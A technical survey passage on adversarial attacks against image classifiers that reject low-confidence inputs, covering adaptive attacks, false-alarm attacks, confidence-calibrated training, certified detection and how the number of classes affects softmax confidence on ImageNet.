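MaxConfidence is the right test only for a system that accepts every input with confidence above a threshold. If a detector also rejects extreme scores, the most confident wrong answer may be the easiest to catch. The worst case is then any mislabelled image within the perturbation budget that the detector accepts, and the attacker needs a loss that favours images meeting both conditions.

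A good example is the noise test from *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), which checks whether the predicted class's lead over other classes shrinks too much under noise. Roth and colleagues reported detecting about 99% of attacked images on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false positive rate of about 1%. They also derived conditions under which detection is guaranteed and showed that the test could often recover the right label.

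According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the original tests used adversarial examples made with PGD. Running PGD further would help against a plain confidence threshold, but it helps little here because a larger logit lead can shrink by more. The attack that worked, used in *Are Odds Really Odd?* and by Tramèr and colleagues, copies a clean image's logits. Tramèr and colleagues eventually reduced detection on CIFAR-10 to 0%. The guarantee's conditions evidently don't cover these images.

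Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defenses, including Roth and colleagues' noise test, even though nearly all of the thirteen papers had already included an adaptive attack. Almost no defense papers included one in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and almost all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues blame the way the defenses were evaluated, since the tools for better attacks were already well known. Many researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out what would break their own. For the noise test, Tramèr and colleagues list a simpler objective and a consistent loss as remedies.

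Tramèr et al. (2020) conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and have to be designed for each defense. A plain confidence threshold is closer to an exception than most defenses, because its acceptance rule determines which loss the attacker should optimize, though the optimizer still needs careful tuning. If the defender adds a second score, that loss is no longer enough and the attack has to be redesigned.

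Papers on newer detectors don't always report this kind of test prominently. *AEGIS* assumes an attacker with full access to the model, but its headline AUROC, 92.1% on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), covers clean images and five fixed kinds of attack. One of the detector's components trains on those same categories. The paper lists adaptive attacks of unknown types among the remaining risks. Its AUROC can't be compared with a failure rate under MaxConfidence.

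Attackers without the model's weights can also aim at the accepted region. HopSkipJump, another attack in CleverHans, needs only the labels the system returns. It starts from an image that already meets the attacker's goal and moves it towards the original, staying near the boundary. If the system returns "rejected" for some images, the attacker can define the goal as "accepted as dog" and start from a real photograph of a dog, so that the boundary the attack follows is the detector's threshold.

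### Attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker may instead want the detector to reject images that the classifier gets right. This is easier than evasion.

In the straight-line example, let M be the right class's lead and m the margin that the threshold requires. To cause a false alarm, the attacker has to reduce the lead from M to just under m, a change of about M − m. Flipping the label requires a change of M, and getting a wrong answer accepted requires a change of M + m. For image 1, with a lead of 3 and a threshold of 90%, the required distances are 0.08, 0.30 and 0.52, respectively. Raising the threshold increases the distance needed for evasion and reduces the distance needed for a false alarm by the same amount.

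Much of this also holds on real networks. If an attacker can flip an image's label within the budget, the right class ties with another for the highest confidence somewhere on the straight line between the clean image and the flipped one. That confidence is at most 50%, so any threshold above 50% rejects the image at that point. Rounding to whole brightness levels could occasionally prevent this. Attacks flip almost every image on an ordinary classifier, so an attacker can also get almost every image rejected. All four images in the example are vulnerable with a budget of 0.8, including the one whose label the attacker couldn't flip.

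At best, a threshold turns wrong answers into refusals. This helps if a refusal is harmless, but not if the refused image shows a stop sign or if each refusal takes up a person's time.

*JevBreak* (2026) measured this effect outside image classification, on seven automated decision systems that send answers below 85% confidence to human review. The threshold worked fairly well on four systems, where attackers could steer only 0.3% to 4.9% of confident decisions without triggering review. The figure was about one in five on two others and nearly nine in ten on the last. But even the attacks that failed to change the answer pushed 66% to 91% of the attacked confident decisions below the threshold, so an attacker who can't control a decision can still overload the reviewers.

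Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lowered a classifier's confidence in its correct predictions and raised its confidence in its wrong ones, without changing its accuracy. After their attack, a classifier can be more confident when it mistakes binoculars for a tank than when it labels a tank correctly. Under the strongest version they tried, which still changed the images very little, about 20% of the most confident predictions of EfficientNet, an image classifier, were wrong. Measuring accuracy over all images doesn't reveal such an attack. The paper gives the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident about, so the ranking by confidence matters as much as the labels.

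An attack that changes a classifier's confidence but not its labels can make a threshold worse than having none. Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten images correctly, and the detector normally accepts those eight and rejects the other two. If an attacker lowers the confidence of five correct answers below the threshold and raises that of both wrong ones above it, the system accepts five answers, of which three are right. Accuracy on accepted images is then 60%, compared with 80% without a detector.

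*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports the same reversal for models that answer questions about images. Its detector uses the model's internal activity instead of its softmax output, and its threshold normally lets through 10% of wrong answers. Under attack, accepted answers were less accurate than the full set of answers in seven to eight of the twelve combinations tested, and moving the threshold didn't help. The area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate as the system accepts a growing share of answers, rose from 0.30 on clean images to 0.80 under attack.

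A failure rate under MaxConfidence doesn't capture false alarms, because refusals don't count as failures. To measure false alarms, an evaluator must also search for the lowest confidence within the same budget and separately report the share of correctly labelled images that an attacker can push below the threshold.

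## Can training keep wrong answers at low confidence?

Most of the classifiers in the attacks described so far learned only from clean images. Ordinary training rewards a network for assigning high probability to the correct class of each training image, but it doesn't directly limit the network's confidence on nearby inputs. The threshold's failures may therefore come from this training rather than from the idea of rejecting low-confidence inputs. A threshold would work if the network's confidence on clean images were above it and M(x), the highest confidence in a wrong class within the attacker's budget, were below it.

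No training can keep wrong answers at low confidence if the attacker's budget is unlimited. A useful classifier is confident about real photographs of dogs, and such an attacker can turn the cat photograph into one. Training can at most increase how much the attacker has to change the photograph.

### Teaching the network to be unsure

Standard adversarial training attacks the training images as it goes and teaches the network to label the attacked versions correctly, with full confidence. According to *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, this works within the training budget ε but gives the network no guidance beyond it, and adversarial examples often lie just outside. The paper's alternative, CCAT, teaches the network to become less sure as an image moves away from the original. Each training step works like this:

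1. Take a batch of images and leave half of them unchanged.
2. For each of the others, run 40 steps of PGD to find the change δ, within an L-infinity budget of ε, that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class.
3. Give the attacked image a target that mixes its true label with the uniform distribution over the K classes.
4. Adjust the network so that its probabilities move towards the targets on both halves of the batch.

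The mixture in the third step is

target = λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

An unchanged image has a λ of 1, and an image changed by the full ε has a λ of 0. The researchers set ρ to 10, which makes λ fall steeply. With ten classes, the targets are:

| Size of the change, as a share of ε | Target for the right class | Target for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
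| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2% | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 63.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 41.4% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 19.7% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Ideally, the network will continue to make the uniform prediction past ε, where it has seen no training examples. When an MNIST "2" was gradually blended into a "7", CCAT's confidence quickly dropped and stayed low in between. A network with standard adversarial training remained confident even about blends that made no sense as digits.

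The softer target also removes a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose there are only two possible images, exactly ε apart, with different labels, and the first makes up 30% of the data. Standard adversarial training can move each image onto the other, so the classifier is trained towards two different labels at the same point. The best classifier under this training gives both images the more common label, for an error of 30%. Under CCAT, an image moved onto the other has a uniform target, which favours neither class, so the clean label determines the prediction and the error is zero.

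### How CCAT did against seen and unseen attacks

The researchers set the threshold to accept 99% of the clean images that the network labelled correctly. They then measured

robust error = (images with a mislabelled version that passes) ÷ (images with any version that passes)

counting all versions within the attacker's budget. If 95 of 100 images have a version that passes, and 38 of those have a mislabelled version that passes, the robust error is 40%.

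The tests covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with ten digit classes. All training attacks used L-infinity, with ε at 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the others. The table gives the robust error under the strongest attack found for each image. "Standard" refers to standard adversarial training, which also used half clean and half attacked images and had its own 99% threshold.

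| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, standard | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, as in training | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Larger L-infinity | 100.0% | 11.9% | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2 | 81.5% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1 | 24.6% | 1.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L0 | 23.9% | 14.8% | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
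| Altered border only | 73.7% | 0.2% | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

After ordinary training, the L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks all gave a robust error of at least 99.9%, even with a threshold, so training makes a large difference. Without a threshold, CCAT also mislabelled fewer clean CIFAR-10 images than standard adversarial training (10.1% compared with 16.6%), though more than ordinary training (8.3%). But CCAT still had an error of 68.4% under the attack used in training, which is too high for a working defense.

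The L2 results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 make CCAT look more robust than it is. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 0.03 gives an L2 distance of 0.03 × √3,072 = 1.66. This is within the L2 budget of 2, so the L2 attacker could make any change that the L-infinity budget of 0.03 allowed and should have done at least as well. Yet CCAT's measured error was lower under L2, at 52.2% instead of 68.4% on CIFAR-10 and 29.0% instead of 39.1% on SVHN. A bigger budget can increase the denominator of the robust error, but this explains only part of the gap. The L2 attacks evidently missed adversarial images that the L-infinity attacks had found, so some of CCAT's measured robustness to unseen attacks comes from incomplete search.

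The paper's SVHN results also suggest that CCAT's errors are hard for attacks to find. The best single run of any L-infinity attack gave an error of 23.6%, while all 84 runs together gave 39.1%. For standard adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. The researchers reasonably take the larger gap to mean that CCAT is harder to attack, but it also suggests that further runs would have found more errors.

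*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) later tested CCAT with a stronger set of adaptive attacks. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who compared DDN with PGD.) With the larger L-infinity budgets, CCAT's error was 24.5% on MNIST and 94.5% on SVHN, compared with 11.9% and 53.1% in the original paper. The two measures differ slightly, because the 2023 measure also counts rejected clean images as errors. But the SVHN threshold rejected only 5% of correctly labelled clean images, which can't account for a rise of 41 points.

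They also found that CCAT rejects images after tiny changes. For 99.3% of MNIST test images, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel was enough to cause a rejection. The training target makes this likely, since 0.02 is about 7% of the training budget and lowers the target for the right class to 55%. If rejecting an image changed by up to 5% of the budget counts as a failure, CCAT failed on every image tested from SVHN and CIFAR-10. (On those datasets, 5% of the budget is less than half a brightness level, so saving the image would erase the change. A change of one full level would survive, and would probably have the same effect.)

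### Reverse cross-entropy

*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* replaces the usual training loss, cross-entropy, with reverse cross-entropy, and uses no attacked images in training. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right class, while reverse cross-entropy makes the network spread the remaining probability evenly among the wrong classes.

The network first learns to give the correct class zero probability and the wrong classes equal probability. For a photograph of a cat, the target is 0% for cat and 50% each for dog and fox. If training produces logits of −4 for cat and 0 for the others, negating them gives 4, 0 and 0, which makes the network an ordinary classifier with its wrong classes tied.

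The tie is meant to put the attacker at a disadvantage. If dog and fox have to stay tied, cat can lose its lead only where all three logits are equal, and the confidence there is 1/3. The attack that stopped at the flip avoided that point by reaching logits of 2.0, 2.1 and 0, where the two losing classes, at 2.0 and 0, are far from tied. A second detector can measure how close the losing classes are to a tie by rescaling their probabilities to sum to one and taking the entropy. The entropy is 0.37 for this attack and ln 2, or 0.69, for a perfect tie.

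This argument covers only the nearest adversarial example. An attacker who continues to logits of 0, 4 and 0 gets high confidence and still has an exact tie between the other two classes. The table shows the effect on a confidence threshold in the paper's tests, giving the AUROC of confidence alone for a 32-layer ResNet facing attacks that ignore the detector. BIM is FGSM repeated in small steps, and the plain C&W attack presumably had kappa at 0.

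| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, reverse | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.7% | 98.8% | 71.5% | 92.6% |
| BIM | 88.9% | 91.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| JSMA | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| C&W | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| C&W, kappa 10 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

These results date from early 2018, before Wiyatno and colleagues wrote their survey, and bear on two of the doubts they raised. Confidence detected JSMA examples almost perfectly on both datasets. It also detected plain C&W examples, but when kappa was set to 10, nearly every attacked image had higher confidence than nearly every clean one.

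Reverse cross-entropy couldn't have changed that last row, because with ten classes a margin of 10 guarantees a confidence of at least 99.96% on any network. Training can only make that margin harder to reach. Reverse cross-entropy did make it harder, as the typical change per colour value rose from 0.93 to 1.81 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and from 13.7 to 23.2 on MNIST.

The paper's adaptive test targeted its density score rather than confidence. The C&W attack, with kappa at 0, was also set to reach the median density of the training images. It failed to reach that density on 1% of MNIST images and 0% of CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training, and on 77% and 12% after reverse cross-entropy training.

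The attack therefore still reached the target density on 88% of CIFAR-10 images. The typical change was 3.9 levels, less than the 5 levels that Carlini and Wagner called entirely imperceptible on the same dataset, although the paper describes the changes as macroscopic noise. That description is more believable on MNIST, where the L2 distance was about 3.5, close to the point where Carlini and Wagner thought people would notice the change.

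### Confidence after standard adversarial training

Standard adversarial training may lower confidence in wrong answers even though it isn't designed to. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared each of 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. The comparison covered clean images and two attacks. PGD follows the network's gradient, and Squares makes random changes until the label flips.

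The AUROC below shows how well confidence separated correct predictions from wrong ones in four CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 89.6% | 9.4% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 85.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 93.3% | 27.8% | 90.8% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 88.5% | 96.4% | 98.2% |

PGD made the ordinary networks more confident when wrong than when right, and adversarial training reversed this. On average across all the CIFAR models, ordinary networks detected Squares almost as well as adversarially trained ones. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained networks overfit to gradient attacks like those used in their training. But Squares also stops early, so one would expect low confidence from any network whose logits change gradually.

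A determined attacker could still get past a confidence threshold despite the AUROC of 96% under PGD, because that PGD attack didn't choose the wrong class with the highest confidence. The attack in the CCAT paper's CIFAR-10 tests did, and it got 47.6% of the correctly labelled images past the threshold of a standard adversarially trained network. The two results aren't directly comparable because the networks and settings differ.

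For ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues tested only five adversarially trained models and one ordinary ResNet-50, using 10,000 images with changes of up to 4/255. The adversarially trained models were less overconfident. The team also plotted precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) against recall (the share of right answers that the system accepts) to show how well confidence identified correct predictions. On this measure, the ordinary network did best on clean images. Under both attacks, the largest adversarially trained model did best and the smallest did worst.

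These curves are weak evidence about confidence, because precision also depends on accuracy. Under PGD, the ordinary network got 0% of the images right, so its precision was zero at every threshold, whatever its confidence. The largest robust model got 44.75% right and the smallest 31.92%, a gap that would separate their curves even if confidence were unrelated to correctness. The researchers also say that five models are too few for general conclusions.

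### Guarantees instead of attacks

To prove that a threshold holds, one needs an upper limit on the confidence of every image within the budget.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) obtains such a limit with interval bound propagation. This method replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it, then computes the resulting range of each logit, layer by layer. Suppose the logit ranges are 0.2 to 0.6 for cat, 0.1 to 0.9 for dog and 0 to 0.5 for fox. Confidence is highest when dog is at 0.9 and the others are at their lowest, which gives 53%. No permitted change can raise confidence above this, though the true maximum may be lower. The paper trains networks to keep this limit low on foreign inputs, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal ones. Its digit classifier has guaranteed low confidence on many handwritten letters,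 though it saw no letters in training.

Confidence is easier to limit near foreign inputs, because a classifier should be unsure of everything there. It should be confident on a clean cat photograph, so near that photograph the limit must apply only to the wrong classes. One way to enforce this is to guarantee the right class a minimum probability. If "cat" keeps more than 10% everywhere within the budget, no wrong class can reach 90%, so a 90% threshold rejects every error. This is less demanding than guaranteeing the label, which may require "cat" to keep more than half the probability.

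*Randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, can prove that the label won't change within some radius of the image, but that proof doesn't guarantee any level of confidence. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the radius had very little correlation with the network's confidence. On ImageNet, many images had a large radius but low confidence. The paper therefore certifies the confidence directly.

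*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the most recent work, describes a detector for already trained networks that provably rejects every adversarial example within an L2 budget ε, but also rejects some clean images. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the network labels an image "dog" with a margin above L × ε, it also labels every image within ε of it "dog", so the image can't be a correctly labelled cat image altered by at most ε. A detector that accepts only images with margins above L × ε therefore rejects every such altered image that the network mislabels.

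Such a detector is a threshold on the margin, set high enough to prove that it stops every attack within the budget. In the example of four images with margins of 3, 5, 7 and 10, the margin changes by 10 per unit of L2 distance and the budget is 0.8, so the required margin is 8. The detector therefore rejects three of the four clean images. On a deep network, the provable bound L on this rate of change is usually larger than the true rate, so the required margin is even larger.

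Other recent work on rejection deals with ordinary mistakes. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) rejects predictions with low maximum probability. It guarantees its error rate using conformal prediction, which calibrates the system on labelled examples. The guarantee holds for any data distribution, but only if new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, and adversarial examples don't. *RAT* (2025) replaces softmax confidence with an estimate of how far an image is from the decision boundary, and reports better detection of mistakes on many benchmarks. An attacker can get around this score too, by moving an image farther past the boundary into the wrong class.

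### Why a very good detector is suspicious

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting adversarial examples can't be much easier than classifying them correctly, at least if computing time is unlimited. The result covers any detector, including a confidence threshold on a specially trained network.

Say that a detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts and correctly labels the clean image, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. From such a detector one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

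1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search within ε/2 for any image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a cat photograph by ε/2 and the detector rejects the result. The search for an accepted image within ε/2 of that result must succeed, because the clean photograph is that close and the detector accepts it. The search might find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean photograph. The detector is robust at that distance, so it labels the accepted image "cat". The same reasoning appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

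The argument also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. However, the detector also rejects clean images that lie too close to the decision boundary.

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. L0, L2 and L-infinity do, but the size of an adversarial patch, measured by how many adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't. The proof also needs a detector that withstands every attack within ε. The search in the second step is intractable on a deep network, so nobody can use the construction to build a practical classifier.

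Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no extra training data. Researchers don't know how to use unlimited computing time to make a classifier more robust, and the evidence suggests that they are limited by data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. Anyone who reports such a detector has therefore either made a breakthrough in robust classification or tested the detector with attacks that were too weak.

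Tramèr applied this check to fourteen published detectors, and twelve implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Hendrycks and Gimpel's ImageNet results, for example, imply at least 76% robust accuracy at 5/255, where the best classifier he considered had 30%. This must concern one of their other detectors, since they published no detection scores for the softmax one. A 2021 paper claimed that its detector withstood L2 changes on MNIST larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large can replace one digit with another.

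A detector that passes the check may still be broken. Roth and colleagues' noise test passed because its implied accuracy was 66%, below the best classifier's 79%, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%. CCAT also passes, because its error of 68.4% on CIFAR-10 implies only about 32% robust accuracy at half the distance.

### What rejection can still add

The reduction still allows detectors to withstand perturbations twice as large as classifiers can, which is a useful advantage. Defenses with certified robustness come close to achieving it. Tramèr compared a classifier with 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4/255 with a detector that had 37% at 8/255, and the detector was efficient enough to run.

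Chen and colleagues show how rejection can help without rejecting every slightly changed image. Suppose a classifier labels every clean image correctly, and each lies at least ¾ε from the decision boundary. Without rejection, an attacker with a budget of ε may be able to fool it. If the system rejects everything within ¼ε of the boundary, the attacker must move an image ¼ε past the boundary to get a wrong answer accepted, which takes a total change of at least ε. Images changed by less than ½ε stay outside the rejected zone, so the system still labels them correctly.

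Their method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), approximates this by running a short PGD attack on each incoming image and rejecting the image if its label changes. It therefore relies on distance to the decision boundary rather than confidence. On CIFAR-10, the radius of this check was only about 18% of the attacker's budget, because at that radius it already rejected 5% of correctly labelled clean images. Tramèr's construction would need a radius of 50% of the budget.

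Chen and colleagues attacked CPR by looking for images that kept the same wrong label, with high confidence, both before and after the check. They also tested a method from *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021), which trains an extra output to estimate the probability the network gives the true class. When the network's confidence is above 50%, this probability is above 50% if the answer is right and below 50% if it is wrong. A perfect estimate would therefore separate right answers from wrong ones, but an attacker can try to fool the estimate too. The table gives the share of images that the system got wrong or rejected when clean, or that an attacker could get mislabelled and accepted.

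| Defense | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 8.4% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 89.5% |
| CCAT | 16.8% | 24.5% | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| Estimated true-class probability | 8.8% | 100.0% | 51.2% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 3.9% | 9.6% | 43.3% | 82.9% |

The plain threshold matched the learned estimate and clearly beat CCAT at the smaller CIFAR-10 budget. *ATRO* (2020) argues that a separately trained rejection rule should do better than a confidence threshold because it can reject inputs that a threshold can't. These results count against that argument, but it may still be right in principle, since Chen and colleagues didn't test ATRO itself. CPR beat the threshold in every column, but by only about seven percentage points at either budget on CIFAR-10.

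## What changes when there are a thousand classes?

Most of the results so far come from classifiers with ten classes. Wiyatno and colleagues doubted that these results would carry over to ImageNet, where the large number of classes usually lowers softmax confidence. Confidence on clean ImageNet photographs does tend to be lower, but there are at least four possible causes: probability can spread across hundreds of irrelevant classes, some classes are nearly synonymous, a photograph may show several objects, and some training methods discourage high probabilities. Only the first is a direct effect of the number of classes.

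### Hundreds of small logits

If we add 997 classes to the classifier with logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the effect depends on the logits those classes get.

| Logit of each added class | Clean cat's confidence | Confidence of the attack that stopped at the flip |
|---|---|---|
| No added classes | 93.6% | 49.3% |
| −10 | 93.6% | 49.2% |
| −5 | 84.0% | 35.1% |
| 0 | 5.2% | 0.8% |

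The added classes make almost no difference at −10, but at 0 they together receive more than 90% of the probability. Ordinary training works against this because it rewards the network for giving the right class a high probability, which the network can do by widening the gap between that class and the irrelevant ones.

The clean cat scores higher than the attack in every row, so a threshold can separate the two within each row, although in the last row it would have to be around 3%. The leak becomes a problem when the irrelevant logits differ from image to image. For example, a clean cat from the last row, at 5.2%, looks much more suspicious than an attack from the row above, at 35.1%.

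The limits on confidence derived earlier show how much room there is for this. At a margin of 5, the highest possible confidence is 0.99 for any number of classes, but the lowest falls quickly as classes are added:

| Classes | Lowest confidence at a margin of 5 | Margin that guarantees 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |

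With ten classes, a clean image with a margin of 5 always gets higher confidence than an attack that stops at a margin of 0.1, because the attack's confidence can't exceed 52.5%. With a thousand classes, the clean image can get lower confidence than the attack.

But this is the worst case, in which every losing class ties with the runner-up. Even then, going from ten classes to a thousand raises the margin that guarantees 90% confidence by only 4.7, to about 9. A ResNet-50 gives some genuine ImageNet photographs winning logits of around 50, so a margin of 9 is well within reach. Having a thousand classes therefore makes very low confidence possible on ImageNet, but not inevitable.

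### What happens to the KL score

The other version of the softmax detector measures the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, which equals ln K minus the entropy. A fully confident prediction gets the maximum, ln K. An even tie between two classes gets ln K − ln 2, which is 70% of the maximum with ten classes and 90% with a thousand. Relative to the maximum, a tie therefore scores much closer to certainty on ImageNet.

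The actual gap between them is still ln 2, or 0.69. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) divides its entropy-like scores by ln K to make datasets easier to compare. This can't change which images a detector ranks as most suspicious, because every score is divided by the same constant.

The KL score separates ties from confident predictions less well when clean images have some probability scattered over the irrelevant classes. If a clean image has 90% confidence and the other 10% is spread evenly over ten classes in total, its entropy is 0.54. An exact two-way tie has an entropy of 0.69, so the detector correctly scores the tie as more suspicious. With a thousand classes, the same 90% prediction has an entropy of 1.02, and the detector scores it as more suspicious than the tie. Confidence alone still ranks the two correctly, since the clean image has 90% confidence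 and the tie has 50%.

This reversal happens only if the clean image has much more scattered probability than the attacked one. If the tied classes have 45% each and the other 10% is spread evenly, the entropy rises to 1.64 and the correct order returns. On ImageNet, the KL score therefore depends heavily on how much probability the irrelevant classes get, which may have little to do with whether the image was attacked.

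### Similar classes and crowded photographs

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, attribute low confidence to similarity between classes. CIFAR-10's classes have little in common, but ImageNet has many that look alike, so a classifier may divide its probability among them. Its confidence is then low even for an ordinary image, because the exact class is hard to determine.

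Suppose a photograph gets a logit of 12 for "Persian cat", 11.5 and 11 for two other breeds, and 0 for each of the other 997 classes. Its confidence is 50.5%. Deleting those 997 classes would raise it only to 50.6%, so the two similar breeds account for nearly all of the lost confidence. A three-class classifier would have the same difficulty if all three classes were cat breeds.

Such images are hard for a confidence detector because an attacker can swap the first two logits and leave the confidence at exactly 50.5%. The swap needs little change to the image, since the right breed leads by only 0.5. How much it matters to confuse two breeds depends on the use. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, consider untargeted attacks on ImageNet somewhat less interesting because it contains similar dog breeds.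 A targeted attack that turns a cat into a stone wall has to overcome a much larger gap.

Photographs with several objects cause a similar loss of confidence. If a cat is lying on a sofa and both classes have a logit of 12, softmax can't give either class more than 50%, however clearly the photograph shows both. Some classifiers avoid this by calculating each class's probability separately from its logit z, as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This would give both the cat and the sofa over 99.99%.

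Hendrycks and colleagues tested classifiers of this kind on photographs from MS-COCO, a dataset whose images can have several labels. The classifiers had to recognize images from classes absent from training. Using the largest logit as the score gave an AUROC of 90.3%, and applying a softmax to the same logits lowered the AUROC by 19.6%.

In both situations, the clean image is near a boundary between two correct or nearly correct labels. A detector strict enough to catch every attack that stops at a boundary will reject these images too.

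### How training lowers confidence

Label smoothing trains a network to be less than fully certain. A typical version sets the target for the right class at about 90% instead of 100% and divides the rest among the classes. With a smoothing setting of 0.1, the exact target is 91% with ten classes and 90.01% with a thousand, so a network that matches these targets perfectly will have nearly the same confidence in both cases.

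Mixup, another common method, trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. According to *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025), stronger blending can make a network underconfident, meaning that its accuracy is higher than its confidence. The paper shows this on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so low confidence doesn't require many.

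Temperature also changes confidence, and it can be adjusted after training. Dividing the cat's logits of 4, 1 and 0 by a temperature of 2 lowers its confidence from 93.6% to 73.6%, while a temperature below 1 raises it. With two classes, changing the temperature can't change which of two images has the higher confidence, but with more classes it can. At a temperature of 1, the Persian cat photograph has a confidence of 50.5%, higher than the 28.8% of an image with one logit of 6 and 999 of 0. At 0.1, the photograph's confidence is 99.3%, lower than the other image's, which is almost 100%.

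A low temperature suppresses the irrelevant classes, so confidence ranks images by their margins. A high temperature gives all the classes nearly equal weight, so confidence ranks images by how far the winning logit exceeds the average logit. Changing the temperature of a thousand-class model therefore changes both the threshold and how the detector ranks images.

### How confident current ImageNet models are

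In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared several generations of ImageNet models by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sorted predictions by confidence into 15 equal-sized groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For example, a group with 80% average confidence and 90% accuracy has a gap of 0.10.

| Model | Architecture introduced | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
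|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 2020 | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt | 2022 | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

Temperature scaling picks the one temperature that best matches confidence to accuracy. It leaves the network's weights and its predicted labels unchanged.

ConvNeXt is more accurate but underconfident, as are BEiT and EVA, the study's other two recent models. Older kinds of model tend to be overconfident. Since average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, ConvNeXt's average confidence must be at least 76.8%, and it is about that if the model is underconfident throughout. After temperature scaling, it is at least 84.6%. Scaling changes only one number and leaves the weights and the thousand classes as they were, but it recovers most of the missing confidence.

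For the Vision Transformer, the same calculation puts average confidence between 78.0% and 85.6%. These averages don't show how many images fall below a given threshold. They fit with SafetyNet's average of 82% on clean ImageNet images in 2017, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10.

The number of classes doesn't directly explain that difference either. A perfectly calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, whether it has two classes or a thousand. ImageNet models make more mistakes than CIFAR-10 models, so they should be less confident. Having more classes contributes to the mistakes, particularly when the classes are similar, but a ten-class problem can be just as hard.

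Results on ordinary mistakes support this. Bahat and colleagues used maximum softmax probability to detect the mistakes of Inception-ResNet-v2, an ImageNet network with 81% accuracy, with an AUROC of 84.2%. The AUROC was 83.4% on CIFAR-100 and 80.6% on STL-10, which has only ten classes. The networks differed, so this isn't a clean test of class count, but a thousand classes evidently don't make confidence useless.

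Temperature scaling can raise an underconfident model's confidence, but it may not work equally well on all images. Hekler and colleagues found that it made EVA's calibration worse on badly corrupted photographs, raising its ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption. A threshold chosen on clean photographs after rescaling may therefore behave differently on noisy or blurred ones, even without an attacker.

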